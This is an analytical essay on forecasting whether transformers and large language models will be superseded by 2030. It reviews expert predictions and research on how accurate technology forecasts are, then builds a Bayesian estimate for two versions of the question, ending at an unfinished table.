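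In his predictions for 2026, Marcus again said that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027. He also expected more work on world models and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules. AMI's funding suggests that he was right about world models, though he didn't specify how much work would count. Work on both approaches could grow without replacing LLMs, and a neurosymbolic system could still use an LLM for most of its reasoning.

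His economic forecast is harder to judge. He wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. He gave no date for the fall, so rising valuations can't disprove the forecast.

Marcus also noted that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had voiced concerns. Their doubts deserve attention because neither man is a habitual critic of neural networks. But nobody can score these concerns as forecasts without knowing what would replace LLMs and by when.

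Rodney Brooks expects no clear successor to today's artificial neurons, the basic units of neural networks, to emerge by 2036. Transformers, DeltaNet layers and JEPA all use weighted units like Rosenblatt's, so the answer to both versions of the 2030 question could be yes without proving Brooks wrong. His forecast has a date and could clearly fail, but people could still argue over what counts as a "clear" successor, as they argued over his prediction of a "next big thing".

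### The case that LLMs will stay

People who expect LLMs to continue can cite LeCun's own concessions. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he calls them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that predicting the next token works very well for programming and mathematics, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆*. These areas are large and valuable, and another approach would have to compete in them before it became dominant.

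In a public debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown argued that scaling up current language models can keep making them more capable. The record since the Davos prediction favours Brown on reasoning. LeCun said in January 2025 that LLMs were incapable of reasoning. A year later, Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, described advanced AI systems as having begun to tackle unproved mathematical conjectures. LeCun could answer that this isn't reasoning in his sense, which involves predicting the consequences of actions. His claim would then be about how the systems work internally, which may not matter to users who get a correct proof.

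Developers can also add what today's systems are missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the 2026 Davos meeting that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". His list of gaps included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. The last three are close to items on LeCun's list. The two men largely agree about what is missing, and the main question is whether developers can add it without starting again. LeCun thinks they need a completely different approach and has dismissed the attempts so far as "warts" added to LLMs.

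People who are adding new parts to LLMs have some support from history, since deep learning has already absorbed reinforcement learning. If somebody finds a way for an LLM to go on learning after its release, that will be one of the breakthroughs Hassabis describes, and LLMs will be harder to replace. The world model could also be absorbed, as a component that an LLM uses when a task involves physical objects. The judge of Version B would then have to decide which part did most of the planning, which might be difficult.

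Hassabis called present systems "nowhere near" AGI. He gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, and elsewhere put it five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036 if counted from January 2026. The breakthroughs needed for AGI would have to come earlier, so his view is compatible with large language models being replaced by 2030 but doesn't require it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made much bolder claims at the same meeting. According to Kahn, he predicted that AI models would do the work of all software developers within a year, reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. Developers will almost certainly still be working when the first deadline arrives in January 2027. The other two predictions are unresolved. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that AI is already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence,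 but this claim can't be scored unless he says how the two differ.

Even if Amodei and Altman are far too optimistic, LLMs could remain dominant, because they only have to stay ahead of the alternatives. Kahn cites an estimate by Cognizant, an IT services company, that current AI technology could unlock about $4.5 trillion of labour productivity in the United States. Cognizant sells help with using that technology, so there is reason to be cautious about the estimate. But its chief executive said that most businesses hadn't yet done the restructuring they would need, which suggests that use of LLMs could grow for years even if the models stopped improving. Usama Fayyad of Northeastern similarly said in 2023 that researchers might find these tools boring in five years while the economic effects were still large.

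LeCun complains that Silicon Valley is "completely LLM-pilled" and that every company is working on the same thing because none dares to fall behind. This may be the best argument against his own deadline, since such an industry is unlikely to abandon LLMs by January 2030. Rush gave much the same reason for expecting to lose his wager with Frankle.

The same fear could speed up a change once it began. If one company showed that another method worked better, its competitors would be afraid of falling behind on that method instead. The transformer became dominant within two or three years of proving better than earlier methods. This fear therefore strongly favours LLMs until a rival clearly beats them, and hardly at all afterwards. Nothing AMI Labs has shown so far comes close to beating them.

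### Why "won't reach AGI" is a different forecast

LeCun often claims that LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He told students in Paris so in September 2026, as Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026). This claim is different from his 2025 forecast that LLMs would be replaced. Even if he is right about their limits, LLMs could remain in use for other purposes, so the claim doesn't help predict when they will be replaced.

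LLMs could also be superseded if they did reach general intelligence, because such a model might be very good at AI research and design its own successor.

In a survey published in a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would yield general intelligence. This is evidence that LeCun's doubts are not unusual, but it doesn't measure the probability that LLMs will be replaced, by 2030 or at all. A respondent could give the same answer while expecting general intelligence to come from an LLM with a better memory, or never to come.

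A forecaster who wants to use the survey needs two more numbers, the chance of replacement by 2030 if LLMs can't reach AGI and the chance if they can. Suppose these are 25% and 10%. Someone who is 80% sure that LLMs can't reach AGI should then give replacement a probability of

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 22%

Someone who is only 60% sure should put the chance of replacement at 19%, so a large disagreement about AGI changes the forecast by three percentage points. A forecaster who is 80% confident would have to raise the 25% estimate to 60% to reach an even chance of replacement. Only evidence that a rival will be ready in time could justify that increase, not arguments about the ultimate limits of LLMs.

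## How accurate technology experts are, and why the end of a paradigm is harder to call

People remember experts' famous mistakes better than their ordinary successes, so those mistakes can't show how often experts are right. Several groups have avoided this problem by collecting forecasts in bulk and checking as many as they could. None of them asked when a dominant method would lose its position, but their results show how accurate experts are on questions that are mostly easier.

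### Forecasts of new technology

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts by nine attributes. Only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a prediction made in 2000 about 2010, the event had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give success rates by this rule of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years for a 20-year forecast.

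Forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert judgement predicted the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so routinely adding a few years to experts' dates would not correct them.

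The research came out of a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project first checked 310 forecasts. In a 2012 extension, analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess and could check 1,055 of them. If technologies that came to nothing left fewer traces, the forecasts that analysts could check would look more accurate than the full set.

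Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each one. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

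The difference between 76% and 14% probably comes mainly from the different tests for success. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental version in use by 2020, so a technology that arrived in 2005 qualified. Under the 30% rule, a 1995 forecast that the same technology would arrive in 2020 would have failed, because arrivals before the middle of 2012 count as misses.

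Kott and Perconti excluded adoption because whether an army adopts a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as technology. The 2030 question is about adoption, so their 76% figure doesn't apply to it.

Computing seems to be easier to forecast than other fields. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but the forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct. Albright attributed the difference to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. This kind of success is a good reason to trust a forecast that a trend will continue, but not a forecast that one will break.

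Open Philanthropy, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, doubted that anyone could learn much from such studies. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. There was also usually no baseline to compare accuracy against, which matters because a forecaster can get 76% right by choosing easy questions. Open Philanthropy was not convinced by the random-guess model that Fye and colleagues used as a baseline. It paid for a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents, but Open Philanthropy found those results hard to learn from as well.

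### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, and in 34 of the 95 that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions.

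The second finding was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how the person arrived at the prediction instead. As a result, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

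| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group has few predictions, but the groups differ. AGI researchers' predictions resemble those of futurists more than those of other AI researchers. The table doesn't show who was right, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

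The finding about 16 to 25 years still holds after the correction, since it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation that such a date is close enough to make the work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove the speaker wrong before the speaker retires.

Research on expert judgement also gave them reason to expect poor results. It shows that experts do well at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and badly at unique tasks without such feedback. Someone who works in AI for forty years might see only two or three changes of leading method, and so get little practice at predicting them.

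### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

More recent forecasts come with probabilities, which makes them easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

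| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters badly underestimated it. The four outcomes are closely related, so missing them doesn't count as four separate failures. But the same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 60 times the amount companies captured.

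Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend. This supports starting from a base rate and adjusting it using many people's opinions instead of one person's.

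Relying on one expert's range also leaves out much of the uncertainty, because experts disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's later panel survey, found that this disagreement made up roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty.

Not every recent forecast has been too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

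On the three benchmarks, experts underestimated how fast LLMs would improve. People who make that error are likely to expect LLMs to stall too soon, which would make their forecasts of LLMs' replacement too high. Experts' underestimation of AI is therefore not, by itself, a reason to raise the probability of supersession. Faster progress could also help a challenger, but the tournament provides no evidence about that.

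### Choosing between two research ideas

An expert who can foresee the next leading method should at least be able to tell which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from conference papers. The two ideas in each pair had the same goal, and the task was to predict which one did better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

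Twenty-five language researchers, most of whom had published on the topic, judged 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about what random guessing would produce. Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

Choosing the best researcher on each topic raised the score to 60.0%. Some of that gain is luck, because Wen and colleagues chose those researchers using the same 45 pairs on which they were scored. The small sample could also have made the group look worse than it was. A group with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer of the 45 pairs right about 9% of the time.

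The team also trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a full test set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full set. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%, because the team showed each pair in both orders and marked the model wrong if it changed its answer.

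The improvement with training fits what Armstrong and Sotala wrote about feedback. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to models with only 8 billion parameters, using results from public leaderboards. Changes of paradigm are too rare to provide 6,000 examples for training a person or a model.

The end of a paradigm could be easier to predict in one respect, because a successor may win by a wide margin, as AlexNet did. But the researchers in this test were shown both candidates and didn't have to predict when the better one would win or whether anyone would adopt it.

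### Few past cases, and related ones

The base rates calculated earlier for the 2030 question rely on at most five or so past paradigm changes. Counting a single case differently changes the answer a lot, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

The cases are also not independent. Cheap graphics chips helped deep learning to win in 2012 and then helped the transformer to beat the LSTM, so two changes partly share one cause. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

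effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five cases with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.7 independent cases (5/3). The 0.5 is a guess, but the result can serve as the number of virtual successes, which the forecaster has to choose in Davidson's formula. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 10, using 1.7 virtual successes gives a 24% chance that something replaces the transformer by the end of 2030, compared with the earlier 30% using five. The smaller number also makes the forecast respond more to new evidence, which is appropriate when there is so little old evidence.

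Armstrong and Sotala also suggest testing a model by imagining that something it leaves out had gone differently, and asking whether the model would still hold. The idea of one leading technique per decade leaves out who built which dataset. If Fei-Fei Li had listened to the mentor who warned her off ImageNet, deep learning might have taken over several years later than it did. The spacing of past changes is therefore partly luck, and a forecaster shouldn't expect the next one to arrive on schedule.

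They also recommend breaking a problem into parts. There are few cases of a paradigm ending, but dozens of a developer choosing one type of layer over another, and those can inform part of the forecast.

### Deadlines that move with the speaker

Plotting a person's deadlines against the dates they were given shows whether the deadlines are moving. The line is flat if the person keeps predicting the same year, and rises at 45 degrees if the deadline moves back a year for every year that passes. The final deadlines LeCun gave in 2023 and 2025 lie on a 45-degree line, though two points are weak evidence of a pattern.

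A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back and still be consistent. Someone who thinks the hazard is a constant 14% a year should say every year that there is an even chance of a change within the next five years, because ln(2)/0.14 is about 5. Moving the date is a fault when someone claims to know that a process will finish by a certain date, then gives a later date without explaining what went wrong.

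Asking for the probability of replacement by a fixed calendar date separates the two. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of replacement within five years and assumes a constant hazard. If nothing has happened two years later, the probability of replacement by the original deadline should be 42%. A forecaster who still says 60% needs to point to new evidence.

It also helps to ask the same people the same question again, because comparing two recorded answers doesn't depend on what people remember saying. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports asking its panel to update a forecast from the summer of 2025.

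### Forecasters with something at stake

A forecast can help a company raise money, whether it sells LLMs or hopes to replace them. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. The leaders may be exaggerating, but the experts in the 2022 tournament guessed too low, so the gap doesn't show who is right.

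Suspicions about experts' motives can also be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular theory that AI experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they checked fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers because people who already expect it soon are more likely to work on it, rather than because working on it gives them a stake.

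A forecaster can adjust for an expert's stake in a prediction by asking how likely the expert would be to make it even if it were false. As an invented example, suppose the founder of a rival company would predict the end of LLMs with probability 0.9 if it were coming and 0.8 if it weren't. The founder's prediction multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises a 20% forecast to 22%. If a researcher without a stake would make the same prediction with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, their prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the 20% forecast to 27%. The founder's prediction should change the forecast less, even though the founder is more likely to make it in both cases.

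By the same reasoning, statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. LeCun's remark that LLMs work very well for programming and mathematics is better evidence than the same remark from someone who sells LLMs.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends balancing sources, since none is free of bias. For LLMs, that means listening to both kinds of founder and to people who are neither. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a prediction would still be convincing if someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had made it. They proposed this test for judging non-experts, but it also works for famous experts if the argument is supposed to stand by itself.

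A forecaster's own score is not enough, so someone else should also grade the predictions. Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were right, according to Hinesight, a futurist's blog. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put his accuracy at 7%, though the two may have graded different predictions by different standards.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction that a method is finished can drive away the money and people the method needs, as the critics of perceptrons hoped. If progress slowed before funding fell, the critics may have been right about the method, but a slowdown that followed a fall in funding is weak evidence that they were.

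Vanston writes in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often don't come true because decision makers act on them. Warnings about the computational demands of attention could also lead people to make changes that keep the warnings from coming true.

The remedy is to forecast the funding and the outcome separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investors move a large share of their money to alternatives by 2028. If they do, the chance of replacement by 2030 is 40%, and otherwise it is 10%. The total is

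0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%

If a famous researcher then persuades enough investors to raise the chance of a shift from 20% to 50%, the total becomes 25% (these figures are also invented). The forecast should rise even if the researcher's technical argument is worthless. Keeping the two parts separate lets a forecaster account for a speech's effect on investors without treating it as evidence about the technology.

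When a researcher correctly predicts that a paradigm will be replaced and also helps build the replacement, the prediction is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, because the researcher partly caused the outcome.

### A successor nobody can name

In 2016 nobody could have named the transformer as the next leading design for language, because its inventors hadn't published it. Kott and Perconti graded the technologies that people had predicted but didn't try to count important ones that nobody had predicted, and they call this omission a profound limitation of their study. A list of predictions can be accurate even if it leaves out the most important technology.

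Armstrong and Sotala explain the difficulty by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people can predict it fairly well, much as project managers can estimate when a video game will be ready. Insight is progress that depends on a new idea, which is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know what the proof has to show. Predicting a new AI method is harder still, because forecasters don't have a statement of the problem.

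Much of the remaining work on version A is incremental, because hybrids already exist. Version B may need a new insight, since LeCun himself said in 2023 that nobody knew how to make a machine learn to plan at several levels.

Forecasters make this mistake when they reject each known challenger and conclude that the incumbent is safe. Adding a separate probability for methods that nobody has published yet corrects this. Such a method would also need time to spread. The transformer took two to three years from publication to dominance, so a method that is to lead by the end of 2030 would have to appear by about the middle of 2028. If methods of that importance appear at a rate of 5% a year, the chance of one appearing in the next 1.6 years is about 8%. Ignoring adoption time and using the full 4.1 years would give 19%.

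Trend extrapolation can't forecast when a new method will end a paradigm, because an unpublished method has no trend. Crowds might do a little better. *Crowd performance analysis*, from CSET, a research centre on security and technology, looked at 16 questions about whether a measured quantity would depart from its historical path, and called the early results promising. But those quantities all had a history, which an unpublished method lacks.

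### Changes recognised years after they began

People can live through a change of method without knowing it. A forecaster who had predicted in 2016 that recurrent networks would soon lose their lead might have looked wrong to many people in late 2018, when Hao's data pointed to reinforcement learning, but the prediction was about to come true.

This fault makes verdicts come too early. A forecasting question can correct for it by setting one date for the event and a later date for the decision. A judge who decides at the end of 2031 which paradigm was leading at the end of 2030 will have an extra year of disclosures and papers to use.

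Waiting to judge a forecast also carries a risk, because once people know which method won, they date its beginnings earlier and earlier. Someone could date the rise of deep learning to AlexNet in 2012, to the speech recognition results of 2009 or to the cheque readers of the 1990s. The judge should therefore apply the measure of dominance written into the question and use the extra time only to establish the facts as of the date being judged.

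### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

Most recent predictions about LLMs are unresolved, so nobody can give them a Brier score yet. They can still gain or lose support as time passes, because each forecast implies some probability that the predicted event would not have happened by now.

Suppose that one forecaster gave a 90% chance of replacement within five years, and another gave 10%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Suppose also that each assumed a constant hazard. If a forecaster gives probability *p* for an event within *D* years, the chance of reaching year *t* without it is

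P(nothing by year *t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*D*)

The first forecaster's estimate implies a 42% chance (0.1^0.38) of no replacement within 1.9 years, and the second's implies a 96% chance (0.9^0.38). The lack of a replacement in that time therefore favours the second forecaster by 96 to 42, or about 2.3 to 1.

| Years without a replacement | Odds in favour of the second forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
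| 1.9 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 9 to 1 |

Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should now give the second a weight of 70%. Their average forecast was then a 50% chance of replacement within the five years. With the new weights and 3.1 years left, the chance is 27%.

A replacement would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If it happened today, it would favour the first forecaster by about 9.5 to 1, so the second could still lose the lead.

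Late recognition weakens the evidence further. If people typically take a year to notice a replacement, the lack of a recognised one today is evidence only about the first 0.9 years, and the odds in favour of the second forecaster drop from 2.3 to about 1.5.

The result also depends on how each forecaster spread the probability over the five years. If the first had said "between years three and five", that forecaster would have been certain of seeing no replacement by now. The lack of one would then favour the first forecaster by 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence. LeCun's 2025 forecast also gave a range of three to five years, so the absence of a replacement in 2026 doesn't count against it.

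Such a forecast becomes testable once its window opens. If the first forecaster had spread the 90% evenly over years three to five, and no replacement had appeared by the end of year four, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by 1.7 to 1. Anyone who collects forecasts should therefore ask for a probability for each year as well as the total. Otherwise, a forecaster who meant "any time now" can later claim to have meant the final year of the window.

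## A complete forecast for 2030 and how to revise it

Version A comes true if, on 31 December 2030, at least three of the five leading developers' best models mix tokens mainly by something other than softmax attention. Past changes of method suggested a starting probability of about 30%, but that doesn't account for what developers are doing now. A second estimate can include this by splitting the event into steps. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements.

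### Version A in three steps

1. By the end of 2028, someone shows that a challenger beats today's standard transformer at the scale of the leading models: 35%.
2. If that happens, the challenger is dominant by the end of 2030: 60%.
3. If both happen, the challenger counts as a non-transformer under version A's rules: 50%.

The product is 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 10.5%.

Kimi K3 is the closest anyone has come to the first step. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Kimi Linear* that their hybrid was the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes K3 as essentially that model scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Moonshot AI reports that K3 turns computing power into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. But the company changed the attention layers, the connections between layers, the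 mixture-of-experts design and the training data at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from linear attention. Moonshot also concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who thinks K3 nearly settles the matter could reasonably choose a probability well above 35%.

Two years for the second step is about as long as the transformer took, and hybrids can reuse most of the transformer's equipment. Recent releases are less encouraging. Raschka's gallery has twelve models of more than 250 billion parameters dated October or November 2026. Only two, Kimi K3.1 Pro and a 560-billion-parameter model in the Ling series, use mostly linear attention, and the other ten have no linear-attention or state-space layers. The developer of the GLM models released a hybrid, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August, but its larger GLM-5.4, released in November, has softmax attention in every layer.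 The developer may just not have rebuilt its larger model yet. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes another new model, trained on 18 trillion tokens, that combines local and global attention.

The third step can fail in two ways. First, developers may keep a new design secret, and version A treats undisclosed designs as attention-based. Second, the winning challenger may itself be a kind of softmax attention, such as sparse attention, in which the model selects a limited number of earlier tokens and attends only to those. Kimi K3.1 Pro now does this in its 24 softmax layers, which select up to 2,048 positions each time. If sparse attention reduced the computation needed for long texts enough, developers would have less reason to adopt linear layers, and version A would fail even though the technology had changed a great deal.

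Under version A, the challenger can still use attention. The probability would be far lower if the question required a model with no attention at all. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids the linear layers help build the query, while softmax attention does the lookup. The attention-free models reviewed in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) all have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

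### Two faults in multiplying steps

Multiplying several probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps succeeded, and that people adjust too little for this. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning enough delegates for the Republican nomination. Silver probably judged the later contests by what he believed at the time, instead of imagining what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

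The same mistake is easy to make here. If a challenger has beaten the best transformers at full scale, several large companies have probably been testing it already. The 60% has to apply to that situation, where adoption is more likely than it looks from December 2026.

A step may also be unnecessary. Developers might switch to hybrids to save money, even if no one has shown that hybrids are better. If the chance of version A without the first step is 10%, the total becomes 0.105 + 0.65 × 0.10, or 17%. The three-step estimate omits this possibility, but the base rate partly makes up for it because past methods lost their lead in many different ways.

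### Combining the estimates

The forecaster now has 30% from history and 10.5% from the steps. One way to combine them is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

pooled odds = √(0.30/0.70 × 0.105/0.895) = √(0.429 × 0.117) = 0.224

Odds of 0.224 are a probability of 0.224/1.224, or about 18%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms.

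The main reason for using this rule here is that the forecast will need revising. Suppose new evidence multiplies the odds by 4. Under the geometric rule, the forecaster gets 47% whether they update the two estimates before pooling them or update the pooled figure. With a plain average of the probabilities, they get 48% if they update first and 50% if they average first.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that probabilities pooled by this rule do not add up. Suppose the 30% consists of 15% for hybrids and 15% for some other design, and the 10.5% consists of 9% for hybrids and 1.5% for the other design. Pooling each part separately gives 11.7% and 4.9%, which add up to 16.6% instead of 18.3%. The objection is correct, so a forecaster should pool once, for the question as written, rather than pool the parts and add the results.

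The post also argues that averaging is right when one of several models is correct but nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, agree, and work out the conditions for other rules:

- Averaging the probabilities is exact if the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Here it gives 20%.
- Multiplying the odds is exact if the estimates rest on independent evidence and started from the same even odds. Here it gives 5%, which is too low because both estimates draw on the same few changes of method.
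- The geometric mean is exact if both estimates repeat the same evidence, or if both exaggerate their evidence by doubling the logarithm of the odds.

None of these conditions describes the present case exactly. A strict Bayesian could also object to any pooling. If whoever chose the three steps had already taken the base rate into account, the answer would be 10.5%. I doubt that anyone can do this reliably with three guesses, so I consider the base rate again by pooling.

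Evidence about which rule predicts better is mixed. In the comments on the post, several forecasters report that averaging log-odds beats averaging probabilities on Metaculus questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found no consistent advantage in its tests. For version A, the choice of rule changes the forecast by only two percentage points, so it isn't worth much of a forecaster's time.

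### Which input matters most

Halving any one of the four inputs lowers the forecast from 18% to about 13%, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. The table shows how the forecast changes as each input varies on its own over a defensible range.

| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 20% to 37% | 15% to 21% |
| Better challenger shown by the end of 2028 | 35% | 20% to 60% | 14% to 23% |
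| Dominant by the end of 2030 | 60% | 40% to 80% | 15% to 21% |
| Counts as a non-transformer | 50% | 20% to 90% | 12% to 24% |

The last input matters most, and much of it is unrelated to how well the technology works. A forecaster who counted linear attention as attention would move towards 20%, because the Kimi and Qwen hybrids would no longer qualify. A forecaster who could see inside every company's models might move towards 90%. Two people who agree about the future of AI could differ by a factor of two because they read the question differently.

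Secrecy also affects the base rate, which does not account for undisclosed designs. If developers disclose a switch 60% of the time, the base rate falls from 30% to 18% and the pooled forecast falls to 14%.

### Version B

For version B, in which LLMs stop being the central component of the leading systems, the base rate was 20%. The steps are the same, but hybrids no longer count as replacements because they are still LLMs. The challenger has to be something like a world model that makes a better general assistant than an LLM.

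Suppose the chance of seeing such a system at full scale by the end of 2028 is 10%. This is slightly above the 8% estimated earlier for an important unpublished method appearing by mid-2028, because it includes challengers that people already know about. Suppose the system then has a 50% chance of becoming dominant by the end of 2030 and, if it does, a 60% chance of counting as something other than an LLM. The last figure isn't higher because a world model might end up as a component of an LLM-based system. The product is 3%, and pooling it with 20% gives 8%.

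The pooling rule matters more here because a plain average would give 11.5%. Changing the first step to 5% or 25% moves the pooled figure to 6% or 12%, respectively.

Version B has a lower probability than version A mainly because its challenger is further from being ready. Someone who expects sparse attention to keep softmax layers in place and world models to improve quickly could still give B the higher probability. Some news, such as the release of a cheap and powerful hybrid, would move the two probabilities in opposite directions.

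### Signs that should change the forecast

The forecaster should write down in advance which events would count as evidence and how much each would count. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method of finding such events by asking experts for nearer-term questions whose answers would be most informative about a distant one. A Metaculus series of the same name (2024) applies the method to human extinction from AI. It pairs the extinction question with each of the four most informative indicators, so that people forecast extinction both if the indicator event happens and if it doesn't.

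The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if version A will come true divided by the probability of seeing it if version A won't. Take a leading developer's flagship built mainly without softmax attention. Suppose this would happen by the end of 2028 in 60% of the futures where A comes true and 15% of those where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, and the revision is:

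new odds = 0.224 × 4 = 0.897, which is a probability of 47%

If the sign hasn't appeared by the end of 2028, the ratio is 40/85 and the forecast falls to 9.5%. The average of the two possible revised forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original 18%. The chance of seeing the sign is 23%, and 0.23 × 47% + 0.77 × 9.5% is about 18%. If the average doesn't match, the forecaster has either made an arithmetic mistake or already expects to revise the forecast in a particular direction, and should do so now.

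| Sign | Likelihood ratio for version A | 18% becomes |
|---|---|---|
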